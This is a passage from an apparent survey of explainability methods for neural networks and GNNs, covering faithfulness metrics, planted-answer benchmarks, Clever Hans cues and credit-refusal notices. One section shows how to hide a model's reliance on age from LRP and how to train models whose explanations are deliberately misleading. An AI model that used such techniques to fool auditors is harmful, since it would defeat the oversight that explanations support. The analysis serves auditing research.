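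This is a good reason to accept imperfect faithfulness, but not to stop measuring it. Under strict sufficiency, a change of one millionth in the output counts as much as a reversed prediction. The theorem no longer holds if only a change in the predicted class counts. Azzolin and colleagues also accept that a smaller explanation can be faithful enough to be useful. The theorem concerns subgraphs, which either include an edge or leave it out. Relevance scores can still be informative when every edge matters, because their sizes depend on what the network has learned.

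Modular GNNs can avoid the problem in principle. In these models, a detector selects a subgraph and a classifier predicts from it. Suppose the detector selects the same subgraph however the rest of the graph changes, and the classifier is injective and receives only that subgraph. Then every change to the subgraph affects the output, and no change to the rest of the graph does. The subgraph can therefore be both small and strictly faithful.

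In practice, information leaks from the complement in several ways:

- The detector gives unwanted edges low scores instead of exact zeros, so some information still passes along them.
- The classifier receives node features that the detector has already mixed with those of neighbouring nodes.
- The final readout includes nodes outside the subgraph.
- Some designs add a virtual node that exchanges information with every other node.

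Azzolin and colleagues tried to close these leaks, with mixed results. Giving selected nodes more weight in the readout improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 comparisons on datasets where a small explanation made sense. Exact zeros raised the faithfulness of one model, RAGE, from 33 to 46 on a set of molecules, but they cut GSAT's accuracy on one artificial dataset from 92% to 53%, probably because they make training difficult. No model scored above 66 out of 100 for faithfulness in any of these tests, but the scale isn't calibrated, so 66 doesn't mean two-thirds faithful.

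The inconsistent edge scores that Tai and colleagues found suggest that a stable detector is also hard to obtain. In one of their models, a strong penalty on the size of explanations made even the scores of important edges depend more on their surroundings, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) write in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* that, in the worst case, an explanation can be unrelated to how the network infers its labels.

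### Stating what an explanation claims

Shanklin and colleagues argue that metrics disagree because the definition of faithfulness is incomplete. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but a list of inputs doesn't make a definite claim. It could mean that the output depends on those inputs, or that they are enough to produce it. Anyone who tests faithfulness therefore has to make three choices:

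- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs to run through the model.
- **Assessment:** which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine the results into one score.

Comprehensiveness makes one comparison, between the full input and the input without the explanation, and counts a fall in output as favourable. A deletion curve averages many such comparisons. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. They conclude that researchers should state these choices and justify them by the purpose of the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues similarly recommend tests with arbitrary changes for high-stakes uses and tests with deletions alone where only minor changes are likely.

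The weak point in Shanklin and colleagues' account is their claim that the metrics share one standard of accuracy. Much of this agreement follows from their framework, which allows only tests that use the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. They mention a rival view, that an explanation must match the model's internal computation, but their framework can't express it.

LRP can explain two networks differently even when they compute the same function. For example, max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₂) are equal when neither input is negative, but at the input (1, 1), LRP-γ with γ = 1 gives x₂ no relevance in the first network and a third of the output in the second. Any test based only on outputs would rank these two explanations in the same order for both networks. Someone who wants to know what the output depends on should count the differing explanations as a fault,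 but someone who wants to know how each network computes the output might not.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their approach to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. A notice has to state the "principal reasons" for the decision, and under official guidance these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

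In 2022, Vijayan Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among factors such as credit history. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

The purpose of the notice helps determine which reference profile to use. An applicant needs to know why the lender refused credit instead of approving it, and what would have been enough to qualify. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a profile close to the approval threshold. Nair and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor, although the procedure also allows one close to the threshold.

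The purpose helps less when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit utilization raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
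| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. If the utilization figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than correcting either named factor.

Ranking factors by the last column isn't a full solution either. The notice would then list credit history and utilization, but correcting both would lower the log-odds by only 4, compared with 5.5 for delinquency and inquiries. Correcting delinquency and one of the interacting factors would lower the log-odds the most, by 7, but neither ranking selects that pair. If either of two factors were enough to trigger a penalty, as with max(a, b), correcting one alone would change nothing, so this ranking would assign no importance to either. Shanklin and colleagues leave the treatment of interactions open, so even a clearly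 stated purpose may not determine which test to use.

### Planted answers

Another approach uses data where researchers already know which part of the input determines the label, and checks whether the explanation identifies that part. Graphs are well suited to this because the correct answers to some graph problems can be computed, whereas they are hard to obtain for images and text. In 2020, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues tested attribution methods on graph problems of this kind in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*. The answer may be a pattern that researchers planted in artificial graphs, or a chemical rule, such as the presence of an NO₂ group in mutagenic molecules.

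Scores on these tests mean little without a random baseline. In BA-2motif, the planted pattern makes up 5 of the 25 nodes, so five nodes chosen at random include one correct node on average. An explainer that picks five nodes and gets two right does twice as well as chance.

The more basic difficulty is that a planted answer describes how researchers made the labels, while a faithful explanation describes how the network predicts them. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argued that this comparison can therefore be unfair to explainers. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes the pitfalls they identified:

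- **A default class.** If every graph contains either pattern A or pattern B, a network can predict A unless it finds B. Its reason for predicting A may then be a bias, so a correct explanation wouldn't highlight pattern A.
- **Redundant evidence.** The network may need only part of the pattern. If a graph contains two patterns that each determine the class, removing either may also leave the prediction unchanged.
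- **A poor network.** If the network hasn't learned the task properly, an explainer may miss the pattern because the network doesn't use it.

Many artificial datasets use a "house", a square with a triangle on top. If triangles occur nowhere else in the data, the network can identify a house from its triangle alone. A faithful explanation would then highlight three of the house's five nodes and recover only 60% of the planted answer, while a less faithful one that highlighted all five would score 100%. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) also lists how researchers generate artificial data among the common pitfalls.

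A fair test therefore needs a network that performs well, evidence that the network can't replace with something else, and no class that it can predict by default. In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber and colleagues designed three datasets to meet these conditions, for experiments they call infection, community and negative evidence. No explainer they tested mastered all three.

Later researchers still had to choose their test cases carefully. When He and colleagues used the Infection task in 2025, they left out people at least five steps from anyone infected, because no path explains the absence of an infected person nearby. They also left out people with several equally short paths to an infected person, since the network could have used any of them.

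Tests based on chemical rules are harder to control. The network that Xiong and colleagues explained combined an NO₂ group with the carbon ring next to it. A benchmark that accepts only the NO₂ group would count any relevance assigned to the ring as an error, even though the network seems to have used the ring.

### What a match shows

If a network relies on the planted evidence, an explanation that matches this evidence shows that the explainer can locate it in this kind of task. In recent tests on artificial graphs by Higgins and colleagues, LRP placed most of its relevance on the planted nodes when the signal was spread over several of them. But a match on artificial graphs doesn't show that the explainer will work on a larger network or on real molecules. Most planted answers also mark nodes or edges only as relevant or irrelevant, so they can't show whether a relevance score has the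 right size or whether the right walks received it. Negative Evidence is more demanding because it also tests whether the score has the right sign.

A match between an explanation and the known answer is much weaker evidence if nobody has checked what the network uses. The z⁺ rule can outline the main object in a photograph whichever class it is explaining, so it could do well on a test that only measures whether it locates the object. On graphs, an explainer may do well without using the network at all. *GraphFramEx*, a 2022 benchmark study, found that personalized PageRank performed best on artificial datasets. PageRank scores nodes by how well connected they are to a starting node, without using the trained network. Gradient methods did better on graphs with a more complex structure.

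There is some evidence that removal scores and planted answers usually agree. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) found that a score combining necessity and sufficiency correlated strongly with accuracy on planted answers on all three datasets. This supports using removal scores to compare explainers when no planted answer is available, but three datasets can't show that the agreement extends to networks that rely on unexpected evidence.

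A modular GNN can select exactly the planted pattern and still rely on other parts of the graph. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if the selected pattern isn't strictly sufficient, some change to the rest of the graph can alter the prediction. In their experiments, CIGA's subgraphs tended to match the planted patterns more closely than GSAT's but were less sufficient overall.

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by making sure they know how the network works as well as how they generated the labels. For example, they can read each edge's contribution in a one-layer linear GNN directly from the weights. They can also test a larger network on graphs that contain only part of the pattern, such as a triangle without its square, before using the network to judge explainers. Knowing how the network works still won't settle every case, because the formula for s describes its model completely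 but doesn't determine how to divide the 0.6 between a and b.

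## Whether an explanation can show that a model's reasoning is sound

A model reasons soundly if it reaches its predictions from the right evidence and combines that evidence in a way that would stay correct in new cases. Suppose a chemist looks at relevance scores for ten molecules that a GNN has classified as mutagenic. An NO₂ group has most of the relevance in each, and the chemist concludes that the network reasons soundly. This inference needs four premises:

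1. The scores reflect the network's computation.
2. The inputs with high scores are the right evidence.
3. A network that uses the right evidence also combines it correctly.
4. The ten molecules represent the rest.

Any of these can be false while the heatmaps look convincing.

### Explanations unrelated to the computation

Some propagation rules produce scores that don't reflect the model's computation. The z⁺ rule, for example, can produce maps that hardly depend on the class. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain* (Azzolin et al.) proves that the explanations from modular GNNs can also fail. The subgraph that the detector selects can have nothing to do with how the model infers its labels, even though the classifier predicts only from that subgraph.

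In their example, every graph contains some red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node. The label depends on whether there are more blue nodes than red ones. A detector can count them, then select the violet node if blue nodes outnumber red ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn that violet means "more blue". The model is always right, but its explanation is a node that appears in every graph and so can't be evidence for either label. The selected node only encodes a decision the detector has already made, and an equally accurate model could swap the two colours.

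The theorem covers five published designs. Each design can reach the lowest possible error with explanations of this kind if every graph contains a suitable node for each class.

Azzolin and colleagues also planted such explanations. They trained three model designs with an extra penalty that pushed the scores of chosen nodes towards 1 and all other scores towards 0. The chosen nodes included background pixels in images of digits and punctuation in film reviews. In 11 of 12 cases, the explanations matched the planted ones with an F1 score of at least 92%, and accuracy never fell by more than two points. A lender could use the same technique to hide its model's reliance on ethnicity, although none of the four datasets involved a sensitive attribute.

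Faithfulness metrics varied in how often they rejected these planted explanations. The table shows the percentage that each metric rejected for one design, GSAT. All the explanations were unfaithful, so a higher percentage is better.

| Metric | Coloured nodes | Digits | Molecules | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity− | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 |
| Fidelity+ | 15 | 38 | 5 | 19 |
| Robust fidelity− | 11 | 99 | 70 | 14 |
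| Sufficiency, swapped complements | 3 | 99 | 99 | 7 |
| EST | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 |

Some metrics miss the problem in a graph with five red nodes, three blue nodes and one green node, where the detector selects the green node as its explanation. Deleting edges doesn't change the prediction, because the detector counts nodes. Deleting everything except the green node doesn't change it either, because zero blue nodes are not a majority. But deleting only three red nodes changes the prediction, because blue nodes then outnumber red ones. Azzolin and colleagues' own metric, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), looks for such cases by keeping the explanation and restoring different parts of the rest of the graph. EST can also reject a faithful explanation if a partly restored graph is too unlike the training data, but they accept this in order to catch more unfaithful explanations.

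These explanations can also arise without manipulation. When Azzolin and colleagues limited another design, DIR, to very small explanations, it classified the coloured graphs with 98% accuracy while highlighting green and violet nodes. By contrast, GSAT selected the digits themselves, and a third design, SMGNN, picked out emotional words in film reviews. The training objective does little to determine which kind of explanation a model produces.

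This result doesn't directly apply to LRP, which explains a network after training. In a modular GNN, the explanation is part of the computation, so training can turn it into a code. Training an ordinary network doesn't push LRP scores toward becoming a code, because it never uses them.

LRP could still repeat the mistake when applied to one of these modular GNNs. Suppose the classifier's output is the violet node's feature, 1, multiplied by the detector's selection score, also 1. Some LRP rules treat gates and attention weights as constants. A rule that treats the selection score the same way gives all the relevance to the violet node. A rule that splits the relevance evenly between the two factors gives half to the selection score, and that half can then reach the red and blue nodes.

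### Hiding an input from LRP

People can also manipulate explanations of trained models. Azzolin and colleagues cite demonstrations by Dombrowski, Heo, Slack and others that this manipulation can escape detection. Most of these demonstrations involve methods that explain tabular or image models after training.

A small network shows how someone could hide an input from LRP-0. It adds 1 to a person's risk score if they are over 30:

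- h₁ = max(0, 100·(age − 30))
- h₂ = max(0, 100·(age − 30) − 1)
- addition to the score = h₁ − h₂

For a 40-year-old, h₁ is 1,000 and h₂ is 999, so the network adds 1 to the score. LRP-0 gives age a relevance of 4,000 through h₁ and −4,000 through h₂, which cancel, and the biases receive the remaining relevance of 1. Age therefore gets no relevance for almost everyone, although the network penalizes people for it. The zero is correct for small changes in age, since a 40-year-old's score would be the same at 41, but it wrongly suggests that the model does not use age.

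LRP-γ is harder to manipulate in this case. With γ = 1 in the lower layer, it assigns age a relevance of about 1.28. But someone who knows which rule an auditor will use can design the network to produce a misleading explanation under that rule.

### The impossibility theorem

Even without manipulation, scores may not answer the question a user has in mind. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, some methods can't reliably beat random guessing at showing how the output would respond to a change in an input. Their theorem covers methods that meet two conditions:

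- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a set of reference inputs.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, meet both.

An input can have the same relevance score in two models that respond differently when it changes. Suppose each model has one input, with a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 1. A complete method must give the input the score f(1) − f(0). If both outputs go from 0 to 2 between these points, both scores are 2. But one output may still be rising at 1 while the other has peaked at 3 and is falling, so raising the input slightly further would raise one output and lower the other. If the method is also linear, this construction extends to many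 inputs. For any score and any behaviour near the actual input, a flexible enough model can have both.

Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that made this invalid inference when it took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measured outcome.

The theorem doesn't cover LRP. In networks with biases, LRP-0 isn't complete, because the biases absorb relevance. In ReLU networks without biases, LRP-0 is complete with zero as the reference, but these networks are too restricted for the proof. Doubling the input always doubles their output, so their output can't rise and then fall as the second model's does. LRP-0 also equals the gradient times the input in ReLU networks, so it would give the two models in the example opposite signs.

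That is only a limited defence of LRP. The age example shows that LRP-0 can miss a dependence over larger changes, and a method doesn't necessarily work just because one theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets, though they didn't test LRP. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods tested were close to random.

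### The source tag on the horses

Even if the scores are faithful, someone has to judge whether the inputs they highlight are the right evidence. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used LRP to compare two image classifiers that performed very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For some horse images, the relevance in one classifier, a deep network, lay on the horse and rider. In the other, an older design based on Fisher vectors, it lay on the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse images had such a tag.

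Lapuschkin and colleagues edited images to confirm that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag in horse images. Removing the tag greatly weakened this classifier's predictions but hardly affected the deep network's. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". Relying on such a cue is called a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. The test set couldn't reveal the problem because its horse images had the tags too.

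Anyone can see that a source tag isn't evidence of a horse, but other cases are less clear. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. Its LRP maps showed relevance concentrated on a few high-scoring switches, not on the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the virtual table so that the ball rolled over a switch again and again. This is an excellent strategy in the video game, but it would end the turn on a real pinball machine, so whether the relevance scores point to good evidence depends on the network's purpose.

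An input that looks irrelevant can be legitimate. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a model that diagnoses a disease from blood pressure may properly use age to correct the reading. Deciding whether a model should use an input requires knowledge of the task, which a heatmap doesn't provide.

Later studies found Clever Hans strategies in models that learn without labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared explanations with pixel-level annotations of the anomalies and found the effect in every model it studied, at least in some cases. Combining several models reduced it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used techniques based on LRP and again found the effect widespread. Many other systems build on unsupervised models, so one bad strategy can affect several applications.

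### Cues that nobody suspects

Success stories like the source tag don't show how often people would miss a cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with models whose faults they had created. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, then checked that the models relied on the added cue.

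The experiments covered plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but not LRP. When an image contained a tag, the maps usually highlighted it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, which affects a large area and has no distinct shape.

The methods also gave the tag substantial relevance when it was present but the model did not rely on it. A bright tag on a heatmap is therefore a reason to test the model, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, but not proof of a fault.

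The evidence from images without the cue is harder to interpret. For the hand X-rays, maps from tag-reliant and normal models had a structural similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps didn't reveal the problem, but this similarity is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. The difference would be of little use in practice because an engineer usually has only one model, with no normal version to compare it with, and two sound models can also produce different noisy maps.

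Their user study gives more direct evidence. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who knew nothing about possible cues gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Even participants who knew about the cues gave it a 3 with SmoothGrad. Only a method that let people test for a named concept lowered the median to 2.

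*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. The two positions are compatible because detection depends on the cue and the images. The horse tags were small, visible and common, so a person looking at heatmaps had a good chance of seeing one, whereas a faint blur is much harder to notice.

### Two models with the same scores

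Now suppose the scores are faithful and the evidence is right. The model can still combine the evidence badly. Let x₁ and x₂ be the numbers of two toxic groups in a molecule, and suppose the correct toxicity score is their sum. Two networks compute:

- Model A: x₁ + x₂
- Model B: x₁ + x₂ − 5·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3)

For a molecule with one group of each kind, both models return 2. The extra neuron in model B is off, so it receives no relevance under any LRP rule, and each group gets a score of 1 in both models. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gives the same scores, and removing either or both groups has the same effect on both models. The explanation is faithful and the evidence is correct for both models.

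For a molecule with two groups of each kind, model A returns 4 and model B returns −1, so model B rates the more toxic molecule as safe. No one could have predicted this from an explanation of the first molecule that depends only on active neurons or on removing groups.

Walk scores can sometimes help show whether a model's reasoning is sound, as in the "dumbbell-arm" interpretation of VGG-16, because they describe how the network combined information for one input. But they leave out neurons that would switch on for other inputs.

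*GNNInterpreter* (2022) generates graphs that represent what a trained GNN has learned about a whole class, instead of explaining one prediction. Some of these graphs matched the true pattern only partly, which suggested that the network was using incomplete evidence. The researchers then built misleading graphs with these partial patterns, and the GNN misclassified many of them. The explanations had pointed to a real fault, but the researchers needed new inputs to confirm it.

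### Graph structure and correct answers

Sound reasoning may leave a recognisable trace in the structure of a computation. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* looked for such a trace in LLaMA-3 8B, a language model that answered questions using retrieved documents. For each of three datasets, the researchers built attribution graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers, as judged by another language model.

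Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections. Influence was spread more evenly across their tokens, whereas graphs for wrong answers tended to depend on a few dominant tokens. A classifier trained on the graphs predicted whether an answer was correct, and its accuracy was on average 11.53% higher than when the language model judged its own answer.

The researchers then tried to change the pattern. In early layers, they strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the retrieved documents. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the generated text. On 667 questions whose documents mixed useful and distracting passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, which is about 34 more correct answers.

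This is useful for detecting errors, but it doesn't establish that the correct answers came from sound reasoning. The study labelled answers by whether they were right, so a lucky guess or an answer from memory counted as correct. Training on these labels doesn't teach a classifier to separate such answers from well-reasoned ones. Easy questions might also produce both more correct answers and differently shaped graphs. The study calls wrong answers "unfaithful", but a model can follow its documents faithfully and still be wrong because the documents are wrong.

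The intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation because it shows that changing attention can change the answers. But it changed three kinds of attention at once, and the researchers measured the gain on the same 667-question dataset where they had found the pattern. It also doesn't show that the graph's longer paths made any particular answer correct.

### From a few explanations to the whole model

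The chemist looked at ten molecules. Whether ten is enough depends on how common a fault is. Since a fifth of the horse images had a source tag, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one tagged image. If a cue appears in one image in a hundred, that chance falls below 10%, and raising it to 95% would take a sample of about 300. Someone still has to notice the cue, and the calculation doesn't apply to kinds of input that the sample didn't contain.

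Reading 300 heatmaps for every class is tedious, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts similar relevance maps into groups that a person can inspect. With it, they found that the Fisher vector classifier used four strategies to recognise horses. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on source tags, one for portrait images and the other for landscape images.

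SpRAy also revealed a fault in the deep network, which had seemed to be the better model. To make photographs square, the researchers had padded their borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. The network had learned to use this padding as evidence for "aeroplane". People had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

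A later test of SpRAy was less encouraging. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) applied it to small datasets. In most of these, only 10 or 20 of 1,000 images broke the link between a cue and a class. SpRAy worked almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. When the cue was the opacity of a watermark, it assigned 30 images to a group of ten, and only 20% of those 30 belonged to it. When the cue was a person's gender, it produced no usable groups.

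Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender had to draw the groups by hand, already knowing what they were looking for. Sometimes SpRAy grouped the images by an unplanned feature, such as a black bar across some tissue images. An auditor looking for any unexpected cue might count this as a success, but it shows that SpRAy can find one cue and miss another. Good groups depended on heatmaps that were consistent within a group and different between groups, which clear heatmaps didn't guarantee.

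Collecting many explanations also can't add information that each one lacks. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) studies explanations that need only be enough to reproduce a prediction, and finds classifiers for which even many of these explanations combined are uninformative. For example, if every explanation is just a green node, combining a thousand of them wouldn't show how the classifier uses red and blue nodes.

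*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* instead judges explanations by using them to train new GNNs, which learn to ignore nodes outside one typical subgraph per explainer. The score is

EGS = 100·(P_guided − P_ordinary) / P_ordinary

where P is accuracy, averaged over the classes, on graphs that differ from the training data. If an ordinary GNN scores 80% and the guided one 84%, the EGS is 5.

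Guidance from the known correct patterns improved the new network on every split in the paper's main comparison, by 0.01% to 10.58%. Explanations from real explainers usually helped less, and gradient × input sometimes made the network worse. On graphs with planted triangles, many explainers scored 0 because their typical subgraph was three nodes in a row. That pattern matched so many parts of the graphs that no nodes were left to ignore.

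But a high EGS describes the newly trained network, and the original may have used the same evidence badly, as model B did. Testing the original in new conditions is a more direct way to find out whether it works there. The explanation can help researchers choose those conditions, such as horses without tags.

### Finding faults and ruling them out

The strongest argument for explanations is that they find faults that don't show up in a model's accuracy. Delzer and Bender's experiments show how large these faults can be. One network had to classify images by the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background matched the class in 98% of the training images. The network scored 97.5% on validation images with the same bias and 51.1% on test images without it. For one of the four combinations of square and background brightness, it was right only 1.8% of the time.

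Explanations also helped to repair these networks. In eight of nine versions of their datasets, a method based on explanations gave the best average accuracy over groups. The most consistent of these methods generates altered images that change the network's prediction and adds some of them to the training data. It raised the accuracy of the network above from 51.1% to 94.5%. Its success isn't evidence for heatmaps in particular, and it needs reliable labels for the altered images, which Delzer and Bender got from a second network trained on unbiased data instead of a human expert.

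Defenders can therefore argue that an explanation can be useful without proving that a model is sound. One confirmed example, such as the Ferrari with a source tag, is enough to expose a fault, while ruling out all faults requires checking every relevant input. This asymmetry has limits on both sides.

Exposing a fault isn't always easy. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study saw maps of a faulty model and didn't reject it. Maps can also raise false alarms, so a suspicious map needs a further test. For the horse classifier, researchers used the heatmaps to decide what to edit in the photographs, and the edited photographs proved the fault.

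Ruling out a fault is also possible if the question is narrow enough. Bilodeau and colleagues show that repeated queries can test whether a model responds to particular inputs, if there is a known limit on how steeply its output can change. In their example, the inputs are ten pixels where a watermark might appear. About 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a meaningful response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method can't certify a whole image classifier.

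Engineers can sometimes get an even simpler guarantee by cropping the source tag out of every image before the classifier receives it. The classifier then can't use the tag, whatever a heatmap looks like. But the engineers have to know about the tag first, and cropping it would not have stopped the classifier from using the padding around the aeroplanes.
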